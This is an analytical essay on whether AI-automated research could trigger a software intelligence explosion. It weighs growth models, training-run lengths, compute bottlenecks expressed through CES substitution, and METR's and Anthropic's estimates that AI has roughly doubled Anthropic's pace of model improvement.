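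Two examples from Ord make the point more clearly, although he uses them to show how strict his conditions are. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. The times have no finite sum, so A has no asymptote. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. These times have a finite sum, so A has an asymptote. If A starts at 1, four rounds take just over two years in both examples. By then A has 620 digits in the first example and is about 3 in the second, where the asymptote is still almost a century away. People living through the first example would call it an explosion, but they might not notice the growth in the second.

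People measuring the growth also could not tell from their data what shape it would eventually take. Ord imagines monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30%. An economist using the standard equation would take this as a sign of an approaching asymptote, but if the pattern continued, growth would be super-exponential and never reach one.

People would notice the top speed of progress, which depends on the size of each gain as well as the length of each round. Three-month rounds that each double efficiency give 16-fold growth a year, while rounds of the same length that each bring a tenfold gain give 10,000-fold growth. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic efficiency now grows 2.5-fold a year, which is a doubling about every nine months. If skeptics could show that rounds take at least three months and that no round more than doubles efficiency, they would have shown that software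 progress can't exceed about three times its present pace. The second claim is harder to show. If millions of AI researchers work for three months between one model and the next, the next model can include everything they found, and it isn't obvious why that should amount to only one doubling.

Ord thinks there is likely a limit to how short each round of improvement can get. An explosion might then start as exponential growth at the pace of human research, become super-exponential while AI shortens the rounds, settle into a much faster exponential once they can't get any shorter, and level off as AI approaches some ceiling on its ability. He told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in July 2026 that recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion. His theorem gives little support to that view, since it concerns only the asymptote. He also points out that a tenfold speed-up,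 with no change in the shape of the curve, would produce a decade of progress each year.

### What takes the time

For the software loop, the longest unavoidable wait is usually the training run. Forethought's comparison of the feedback loops uses a 2025 estimate of three months for this. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that the training time of leading language models had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Training runs were therefore getting longer while AI was taking over more of the research.

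Companies partly choose how long a training run lasts, so longer runs are weaker evidence against ever-shorter rounds than they first appear. A company that wants the best possible model by a certain date can start now and train for longer, or start later with better methods and chips. If methods and chips together improve at a continuous rate g, the value of a run of length L is proportional to L·e^(−gL), which is highest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, which makes g about 1.4 and the best length about 8.6 months. If runs keep lengthening at the rate Epoch measured, companies would reach that length around 2027 and have no reason to train for longer.

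The same formula implies that training runs should get shorter in an explosion. If algorithms became twice as efficient every month on a fixed stock of chips, the best length would fall to about six weeks, because a company that trained for longer would be using outdated methods. Real training runs presumably have a minimum length, which the formula doesn't include.

The training run is also only part of a round. Companies first run experiments at various scales, generate synthetic data, and train models they never release, as Denain and Wu (2026) write in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Epoch AI notes that after the run, weeks or months often pass before the company announces the model. Some of that delay may not lengthen the round, since a company can use a new model in its own research before announcing it. If the company requires thorough safety tests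 before that internal use, the tests count toward the generation time.

Rounds that involve hardware are longer still, and Ord puts the time to replace today's most advanced method of printing chips in decades.

### Improving without retraining

In reply to the argument from training time, proponents say that many improvements don't need a new large training run. A company can fine-tune an existing model, which means continuing its training briefly on new material. It can also write better instructions and tools for the model, let it compute for longer on each problem, or find cheaper ways to run it. Some of these rounds are very short. Ord gives the example of an AI agent that takes seconds to redesign its own "scaffold", the software that surrounds a model and lets it act.

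Ord doubts that such short rounds could sustain an explosion. They improve only a small part of what makes an AI system good, so an agent that keeps rewriting its scaffold while the model inside stays the same will probably soon run out of improvements. This seems right for scaffolds, but less clearly for the training that follows the first, largest stage. Ord himself credits much of AI's recent progress to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which companies apply to a model after that stage. He suggests requiring companies to report the generation times of the two stages separately. Until they do, outsiders can't tell how much of a typical gain has to wait for the slower stage.

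Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson offered a different reply in the study that put r between 1 and 4. They argued that AI researchers could make training faster, so that each generation arrives sooner than the last. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) roughly estimates how much this would slow acceleration. Suppose that, without retraining, software has to double in efficiency five times before the pace of progress doubles. To double the pace of the whole loop, the company must also halve its training time. It can do that by using one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the computing power. Each doubling of the pace then requires six doublings of efficiency instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

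The delay is greater if automation comes suddenly, while training runs are still long. Forethought modelled a company whose software would initially double in efficiency about once a month, and calculated how long the equations take to reach infinity.

| Doublings of software needed to double the pace | No retraining | Retraining, first run of 30 days | Retraining, first run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
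| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Forethought concluded that an explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months unless training runs are already much shorter than three months when it begins, or improvements that need no retraining turn out to be large. Even ten months may be too short, because in Forethought's model the company can keep adding to one long training run, which is easier than starting again from scratch. The model also allows training time to shrink towards zero, which Ord thinks won't happen. If he is right, the last stretch before infinity would be slower than in the model.

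None of this affects whether progress accelerates. In the growth model, the pace of progress doubles after every 1/(λ−β) doublings of software, which is ten doublings when λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5. Retraining raises that number to eleven. If β is larger than λ, progress slows down even if each round takes no time.

Training time is a more serious problem for the shortest forecasts. Cotra's "naive extrapolation" puts superintelligence within a year. At three months per run, only four new models could be trained one after another in that time, so either each would have to be a very large improvement on the last, or much of the improvement would have to happen between models.

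## Whether thinking can replace computing power

Researchers usually can't work out what would make a model better by reasoning alone. They have to train models with and without a new method and compare the results, which takes chips. If the number of chips stays fixed, a million new AI researchers will produce ideas faster than they can test them.

Skeptics grant that AI researchers would help at first, by choosing better experiments and wasting less computing power. But they argue that those savings run out, while each new idea takes more experiments to find than the last. Progress then slows, however many AI researchers the company runs. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson called this one of the strongest objections to a software-only explosion, although he didn't find it convincing.

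### How a fixed input limits progress

Economists describe this kind of limit with a formula called the CES function, short for "constant elasticity of substitution":

Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is research compute and L is cognitive labour. Each is a multiple of its present level, so all three start at 1. The weight α, between 0 and 1, is the importance of compute relative to labour at that starting point. The exponent ρ determines how easily labour replaces compute, and it gives the elasticity of substitution through σ = 1/(1−ρ). This σ measures how easily thought can replace experiments, while Tadepalli's measured how easily one research task can replace another.

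If ρ is negative, the inputs are complements, and compute sets a ceiling on Y. As L grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero and Y approaches α^(1/ρ)·K. If α is 0.5 and ρ is −0.4, α^(1/ρ) is 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7, so without more compute, no number of AI researchers could make software improve more than 5.7 times as fast as it does today. If ρ is 0, the formula becomes Y = K^α · L^(1−α), which has no ceiling.

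With compute fixed and α at 0.5, the pace of progress as a multiple of today's is:

| Labour, relative to today | ρ = −0.4 (σ ≈ 0.71) | ρ = −0.2 (σ ≈ 0.83) | ρ = 0 (σ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 million times | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Without limit | 5.7 | 32 | no limit |

(These figures ignore duplicated effort, which would make every speed-up smaller.)

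The three cases barely differ when labour increases tenfold, so researchers can't tell from AI's early effects on research which one is right. METR's estimate that Anthropic has doubled its pace doesn't settle the question either, because a doubling takes 4 times the labour if ρ is 0 and 5.2 times if ρ is −0.4, and nobody can measure AI's contribution precisely enough to distinguish the two. But the cases differ greatly at a thousandfold increase, which is roughly what Chan and colleagues expect from expert-level AI.

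The ceiling also depends heavily on α. Davidson used 0.5 throughout and considered the choice of α less important than that of ρ. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated that AI companies spend about two-thirds of their research money on compute, which suggests an α of about two-thirds. With that value, the ceiling for ρ = −0.2 drops from 32 to 7.6.

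### What this does to the explosion condition

In the growth model, research effort came from labour alone. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, replaced it with a CES combination of labour and research compute, and found that the condition for an explosion on fixed chips depends on σ:

- If σ is above 1, progress accelerates when r is above 1, as before.
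- If σ is exactly 1, progress accelerates when (1−α)·r is above 1.
- If σ is below 1, progress can't keep accelerating unless β is negative, so that ideas get easier to find over time.

Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β implausible, because human researchers could then set off an explosion without any help from AI.

In the middle case, where ρ is 0, there is no ceiling, but an explosion still requires r to exceed 3 if α is two-thirds. Ho and Whitfill point out that this is equivalent to dividing their estimates of r by three, which puts all of them below 1. Their highest estimate, 1.89 for language models, becomes 0.63. Davidson wrote that the returns in this case look "comfortably good enough" for an explosion. But with his α of 0.5, r would still have to exceed 2, and most published central estimates are lower.

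Progress can also accelerate at first and then slow down. It accelerates as long as the product of r and the percentage increase in Y from 1% more labour is above 1. Suppose r is 3, α is 0.5 and ρ is −0.4. At first, 1% more labour raises Y by 0.5%, so the product is 1.5. As labour grows, each extra 1% raises Y by less. The product falls to 1 when labour has grown about 5.7-fold, and progress slows from then on.

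### Evidence from factories

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* put numbers on the objection. Nobody had a good estimate of σ for AI research, so Epoch AI used one from American manufacturing, where the economists Oberfield and Raval had estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. That makes ρ about −0.4. Epoch AI concluded that with this value, an explosion would end before software became ten times as efficient. It didn't show the calculation, but the example with r at 3 gives much the same result.

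Epoch AI offered two further reasons to expect a bottleneck. First, of the software fields it had studied, AI had the fastest growth in computing power for experiments and the fastest progress, both three- to fourfold a year. Second, programmers had been automating parts of their own work for decades, most recently with language models, without dramatically accelerating research. The second reason looks weaker now that METR has found that the pace at Anthropic has doubled, though a doubling is still well below the lowest ceiling in the table. Epoch AI admitted that all this evidence was of low quality and couldn't rule out a σ of 1 or more, but still thought people should treat a software-only explosion as unlikely by default.

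Davidson replied in April 2025 that AI research differs from a factory in ways that make ρ higher. He also questioned how far the factory data can be extrapolated. Studies of ρ typically cover settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, whereas an explosion would change it by a factor of thousands or millions. This gap is an equally good reason to distrust the ceiling of 5.7 and the ρ of 0 that Davidson's earlier work on the software explosion had assumed.

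He also observed that studies of longer periods find values of ρ closer to 0. One explanation is that firms eventually redesign production around whichever input is plentiful. A factory might need decades for this, but AI researchers who think very fast might reorganise their work in days or weeks. However, they would have to find out by experiment which ways of doing research succeed with little computing power, so a shortage of chips might delay the reorganisation.

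A better argument is that the factory studies measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Davidson cited a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median answer was six times. With ρ at −0.4, the formula gives about the same limit for an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers. Eight guesses are thin evidence, but the distinction between more researchers and better ones matters. A researcher who picks the right experiment first time saves computing power in a way that ten mediocre colleagues may not, yet in the formula that researcher is equivalent to some number of mediocre ones.

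Davidson bases his own estimate of ρ mainly on how high the ceiling could plausibly be. He argues that unlimited AI labour could shrink experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every layer of the software, whereas a washing-machine factory has few such opportunities. He therefore finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, which puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. This estimate is an intuition informed by conversations with AI researchers, and he concedes that a skeptic could accept a low ceiling.

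He also objects that the CES formula treats research as limited by its weakest part. There may be several routes to much better AI, such as learning from small experiments, improving scaffolds or having AI generate its own training data, and only one has to avoid the bottleneck. However, that route would have to keep yielding improvements long enough to sustain the explosion, and Ord's argument that scaffolds soon run out of improvements suggests that some routes could not.

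Davidson put the chance of a software explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10–40%. He defined such an explosion as effective training compute increasing at least 100,000-fold within a year, without new hardware. At the recent pace of about threefold a year, that would take more than ten years, so progress would have to average over ten times its present speed. With α at 0.5 and ρ at −0.4, such an increase is impossible. Forethought gave even odds to a much less demanding event, which was only that the software loop would accelerate. A person could therefore consistently expect the loop to accelerate without expecting a 100,000-fold increase within a year.

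### What counts as an experiment

Davidson's most important reply is that research needs chips only to run experiments. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can train twice as many test models of a given ability on the same chips. Both inputs in the formula then grow with A. Doubling both inputs doubles Y whatever the value of ρ, so the bottleneck disappears and the condition for an explosion is again that r exceeds 1.

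This works only if better software reduces the computing power that the necessary experiments require. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* raised the possibility that it doesn't, or not by much. Skeptics can say that tests on small models reveal little about large ones, so the scarce input is near-frontier experiments, which are test runs close in scale to the largest models. Davidson gives the example of a run that uses 1% of a company's computing power. Better algorithms make the test model and the frontier model more capable in the same proportion, so the company can still run only a hundred such tests at once.

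Davidson replies that if near-frontier experiments were a true bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past decade, and it didn't. The largest training runs grew much faster than the world's stock of AI chips during that time, so the world could run fewer of these experiments. His reply is weaker when applied to a single company, because the leading companies may have kept up their own number of experiments by acquiring a larger share of the chips.

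### The record of four companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the staff and computing power that AI companies pay for. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with one observation per company per year, 27 in all. A company that wants to keep its costs down will change its mix of staff and computing power when their relative prices change. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power, the percentage by which the company increases its computing power per employee is an estimate of σ.

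Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over this period, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it. If labour and compute were complements, that share would have shrunk, because each researcher could use only so much compute. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which means that labour and compute replace each other easily and there is no bottleneck.

They then reran the analysis with near-frontier experiments as the input instead of raw compute. The number of these experiments is research compute divided by training compute. Although each unit of compute got cheaper, training runs grew so much that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that staff were a poor substitute for them. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but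 this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

Changing one definition reverses the answer because the price then rises instead of falling, while the companies' spending stays the same.

Neither estimate deserves much confidence. The companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. An incorrect ratio would not distort the estimates if the true one were constant, but assuming a constant ratio also means assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. The data therefore contain no case of a company replacing experiments with staff, and the figure of −0.10 reflects only how headcount moved with prices once training compute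 is accounted for. Whitfill and Wu warn that it "could be badly wrong" for this reason. The ratio is also doubtful, because Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

The higher estimate is also fragile. It dropped from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, which would make labour and compute weak complements rather than substitutes. With α at 0.5, the lower figure still puts the ceiling at roughly 300 times today's pace, high enough for a very large explosion to happen before progress reached it. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

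### Do small experiments carry over to large models?

The choice between the two definitions depends on how much researchers can learn from small models. Whitfill and Wu represent this with a number, x. If results from runs a thousandth the size of frontier runs carry over reliably, x is 1,000, and the company can do a thousand times as many useful experiments. But a fixed x, however large, doesn't change the condition for an explosion, because it raises the number of experiments only once. The bottleneck would disappear only if x kept rising as AI researchers got better at learning from small experiments.

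The most direct evidence comes from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues' *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), whose low estimate of scale-independent progress made such a difference to r. They trained small models of several sizes to see whether an innovation's benefit grew with scale.

Most of the innovations tested in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* were about equally useful at every size. The exception was the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. It needed 7.9 times less computing power than its predecessor, the LSTM, to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. An early Transformer's advantage, extrapolated to 2023 training budgets, was 352-fold. Dividing computing power better between larger models and more training data, which also matters more at large scale, contributed a further factor of 3.7, and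 everything else a factor of 2.6. The total is about 3,360-fold, roughly half the 6,930-fold in an earlier version of the paper, but the pattern is the same.

Results from small models carry over for most innovations, but those innovations account for little of the progress. Gundlach and colleagues warn that the important ones may look unimpressive or even harmful in small tests, and that researchers may not recognise them without using a lot of computing power. Small tests misled researchers about how to divide computing power between model size and data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues derived a rule that gave too little weight to data, partly because their models were small. Many researchers followed the rule until DeepMind corrected it in 2022.

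The Transformer result also gives proponents some encouragement. Gundlach and colleagues detected the Transformer's growing advantage by comparing how quickly each design improved with size, using models with at most 29 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards. Someone who had made the same comparison in 2017 might have foreseen much of the later gain without any near-frontier experiments. But Gundlach and colleagues knew in advance which design to test, and their 352-fold figure is itself an extrapolation from small models, so it can't prove that such extrapolations are reliable.

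Findings by Gundlach and colleagues weaken Davidson's argument that progress never slowed as near-frontier experiments became scarcer. If an old innovation becomes more valuable as models grow, measured efficiency can rise steadily even when discoveries slow sharply or stop. They give the example of a Transformer that uses only part of its network for each input. As models get larger, its efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, but relative to an ordinary Transformer it stays about twice as efficient at every size.

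Other researchers have moved toward the same view. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most software progress may come from better data, and that much of the measured gain may come from scaling up a handful of innovations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, assumes that algorithms help equally at every scale and leaves testing that assumption to future work. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues are also limited, because they used small models, didn't test improvements in data, and included no innovations after 2023, before reinforcement learning became a major source of progress.

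### Better algorithms on the same chips

Even if AI researchers could find the important innovations without much computing power, a company with a fixed stock of chips might not benefit from them. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which capability equals min(A, T)·T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help only until A reaches T. After that, capability stays at T² until the company gets more chips.

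They also suggest that researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because their employers were planning ever larger training runs. If the number of chips stopped growing, the same researchers would have a reason to look for algorithms that get more out of a run of fixed size, as academics with small budgets already do. Economists call this directed technical change. The record at small scale isn't very promising. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms improved only about 20-fold at the smallest budgets and much more at the frontier, though nobody has ever put millions of researchers to work on the problem.

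A fixed stock of chips may also be large, so today's companies could immediately use any innovation that helps at today's scale. One as valuable as the Transformer would be worth more than eight doublings of efficiency. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* therefore concludes that scale-dependence can support arguments for or against a software-only explosion. Much depends on how many such innovations remain and whether AI can find them.

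So far, AI agents seem better at finding small improvements than large ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while spending on human researchers kept bringing gains for longer. The budget covered both the agents' thinking and the chips for their experiments, so they stalled because they ran out of good ideas rather than chips. This result comes from a single run, and better agents may get further.

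## What holds back AI companies today

A shortage of programmers, ideas worth testing, or the computing power to test them can hold back a company trying to improve its AI. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies. More AI labour could help a great deal if these companies are still short of labour, but it will do little without more chips if compute is the main remaining limit.

### What researchers say

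METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees between August and October 2026. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one of them said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the company's faster progress. *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (Barlark, 2026), an AI-written article, quotes a researcher who was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code".

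Easier coding seems to have mainly shifted the limit to chips, since a company that can implement ten ideas in an afternoon needs enough chips to test all ten. But these are only a few remarks from one company, and the one about hiring suggests that people still matter.

Companies' spending also suggests that compute is what holds them back. Ho and Whitfill estimate that it takes about two-thirds of their research budgets. If 90% of research and development compute already goes to experiments, as in the estimate for OpenAI that Cunningham and colleagues cite, a company that gave up its final training runs entirely could run only a ninth more experiments. To run substantially more, it would have to buy chips or use ones that now serve paying customers.

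The labour AI has added is harder to measure. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics, between February and April, and asked about speed and value separately. The median estimates were that AI made respondents three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR worded the value question. Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though the project hardly needs one.

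Even the lower figures may be too high. In a METR experiment in early 2025, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. METR's own staff, who know about this result, reported smaller gains in the survey than any other group. AI has improved greatly since then, but the experiment has become harder to repeat. METR (2026) reported in February that its newer data were missing the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most, so the measured benefit was probably too low.

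One way around this is to compare two AI models, so that nobody has to work without AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the more capable Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the other group did in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up from a better model alone. This was a pilot with a single task, which had a clear score, unlike much research.

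### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on a whole company is METR's assessment of Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they drew on interviews and internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment. It disclosed that Anthropic had offered one team member a job, which they declined, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed their work.

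Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The benchmark evidence is that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

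That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. As Brinsa explains, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier rate looks too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

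Unreleased models strengthen the case that the pace of progress has really changed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. With public models alone, someone could argue that progress had jumped once and then returned to its old pace.

But a trend can speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of capability, seemingly because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models' scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. METR's baseline period includes the months when companies first introduced reasoning models, so the switch to them could explain some of the increase.

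METR judged that AI caused most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps about 80%, while other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. Its evidence for the 80% is mostly secret, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers reported "signs of life" there.

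*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR also expected no significant shortage of compute for experiments during that time. This is compatible with the account of the researcher who felt limited by ideas and compute, because more compute can help a researcher even when the company has no trouble getting more.

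Outsiders can't check the finding on bottlenecks because Anthropic redacted the details, along with estimates of algorithmic progress and other intermediate measures. Anthropic told METR that the information could speed up other AI developers.

Anthropic's own estimate was not far from METR's. In August, the company publicly put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. The private version of the report gave a central estimate just below twofold, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one indicator in that version implied a speed-up of 1.97 times.

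### From faster researchers to faster progress

Because researchers also need compute, a company whose researchers work twice as fast does not make progress twice as fast. Ryan Greenblatt proposed a simple formula for the difference in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

software progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Each quantity is a multiple of what it would have been without AI's help. Labour here measures how fast people work, so a value of 4 means the company gets as much from its staff as it would if they had no AI but did everything, including thinking and attending meetings, four times as fast. Having four times as many employees would help much less, because they would duplicate each other's work. The formula is the CES function with ρ = 0, so it has no ceiling. Greenblatt trusts it only for increases of less than about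 thirtyfold.

Better software is also only part of AI progress. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of progress to it and one-third to larger training runs. Researchers who work four times as fast with the same research compute therefore improve software 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast, and overall progress speeds up by

⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓ ≈ 1.75 times.

To double overall progress, software has to improve 2.5 times as fast, which requires a labour speed-up of about 5.3. Greenblatt considers exponents of 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute somewhat plausible, as well as the reverse. The required labour speed-up would be 3.7 with a labour exponent of 0.7 and 21 with an exponent of 0.3. So even a perfect measurement of how fast Anthropic's models are improving would leave a wide range of estimates for how much AI helps its researchers.

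### How much credit the chips deserve

The main challenge to METR's 80% comes from the same formula. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argued that if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but that doesn't rule out faster growth in research compute.

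Suppose AI multiplies the productivity of a fixed staff by K. Each additional chip for experiments then becomes more valuable, because the researchers have more ideas ready to test. If chips have a constant price and each unit of progress is worth the same to the company, it should keep adding chips until research compute has also grown K-fold. Progress then rises by

K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K,

with 55% of the increase, measured in logarithms, due to labour and 45% due to compute. Tadepalli applied this split to METR's 80%. AI's share falls to 0.55 × 80% = 44%, compute gets 36%, and other factors keep the remaining 20%.

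The two explanations imply very different amounts of help from AI:

| Labour speed-up from AI | Overall progress if research compute stays on trend | Overall progress if research compute grows by the same extra factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 4 times | 1.8 times | 3 times |
| 5.3 times | 2 times | 3.9 times |
| 12 times | 2.9 times | 8.3 times |

If Anthropic scaled up its research compute as Tadepalli describes, AI only needed to make its researchers 2.5 times as fast to double the company's rate of progress. Without the additional compute, the same AI would have made progress 1.4 times as fast.

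Tadepalli acknowledges that the price of chips is probably not constant, since a company has to buy more of them or take them from other uses. If chips get more expensive as the company uses more, it adds fewer, and AI's share of the joint effect rises. That share is (0.55 + e)/(1 + e) when each doubling of research compute raises the cost of another chip by a factor of 2^e. For the share to reach 80%, the cost has to rise about 2.5-fold with each doubling. According to Barlark, Tadepalli also calculated that if labour and compute are complements, AI's share stays below 75% even when the cost quadruples.

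The claim that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration also depends on the exponents. If labour's exponent is 0.7, AI accounts for 56%. Tadepalli replies that companies spend more on research compute than on staff, which suggests that labour's exponent is below 0.55. With Ho and Whitfill's exponent of two-thirds for compute, AI's share would be about 27%.

A more serious weakness is that Tadepalli infers what Anthropic did from what it had reason to do. Research compute was already growing before AI helped much, so it can explain an acceleration only if it grew faster than before. If compute normally triples each year, as Thomas Kwa of METR estimates, and AI's help grew from almost nothing to 2.5-fold within a year, research compute would have had to grow about 7.5-fold in that year. Anthropic may have come close by moving chips from other uses to research, but the public evidence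 doesn't show whether it did.

Even complete data would not settle how much of the speedup to attribute to AI, because the question "how much did AI cause?" has two meanings. The first includes the effect of the added compute, since Anthropic would have had little reason to expand its research compute so much without AI's help. The second covers only the smaller speedup that AI would have produced without the added compute. Tadepalli suggests that METR may have counted the effect of the additional compute as AI's, which is defensible under the first meaning.

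The second meaning is the one that matters for a software-only explosion. If Tadepalli is right, METR's doubling overstates what AI could do on fixed chips. The doubling may still be a fair guide to the next year or two if Anthropic can keep expanding its research compute. His argument also gives more reason to think that limiting research compute would slow AI down.

The answer could affect how Anthropic applies its safety policy, which sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Progress meets the threshold if it is twice as fast as before and the speedup plausibly comes from AI automating research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), finds it plausible that models from July had crossed an early warning threshold,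 but agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

### What the companies' own figures measure

A direct measurement of the labour speed-up would help decide between these explanations. Anthropic publishes several figures that might seem to provide one. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, the company's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

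Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Engineers also use Claude for work they would never have done by hand. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped over 800 fixes for a class of errors. The fixes were useful, but the engineer in charge thought they would have taken a person four years, and nobody would have spent that long on them.

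Kwa (2026), writing in a personal capacity, calculated how much more productive researchers would be if they produced eight times as much code. He assumed that they used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. If research output is code^0.5 × other work^0.5, they become √8, or about 2.8, times as productive.

Productivity rises by about the same amount, between 2.75- and 2.91-fold, whether code and other research work are strong complements (σ = 0.5) or good substitutes (σ = 2). If they are complements, researchers will have moved most of their coding time to other research, so they must write code about 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much of it. If they are substitutes, researchers will have moved time towards coding, so a 4.8-fold speed-up is enough to explain the same output.

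Kwa's estimate depends much more on whether a line of code is still as valuable as it used to be. In METR's early-2025 experiment, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines for the same kind of task when they could use AI, though that figure is very uncertain. If Anthropic's code is longer by the same factor, and AI helps less with the most important code, Kwa's estimate falls to about 2. His original figure of 2.8 rises to 3.2 if AI also makes everything other than coding 1.3 times as fast. His central estimate is about 2.5.

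Staff's own estimates are higher. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 research employees about Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with it as without AI. Greenblatt's guess for the same model was only about 1.55 times. By October, employees answering informal Slack polls with emoji said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast on average. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence.

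Kwa's figure of 2.5 is close to what Tadepalli's explanation requires. Under Greenblatt's formula, AI would have to help about twice as much if research compute had stayed on trend. But Kwa's figure covers only coding, and it dates from the spring, when Anthropic had weaker models. If AI was helping much more by October, that could support the other explanation. The code counts and polls aren't good enough to show which explanation is right.

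Anthropic also estimated that AI led 26% of its research and development in August 2026, up from almost nothing in February, according to Waldvogel (2026) in *Anthropic says its chatbot Claude is taking over the work*. Claude counts as leading when people only supervise and give high-level direction. The figure leaves out AI's help with the other 74%, so it can understate AI's effect. It can also overstate that effect, because Claude may lead the easier tasks while the company waits for people to finish the rest.

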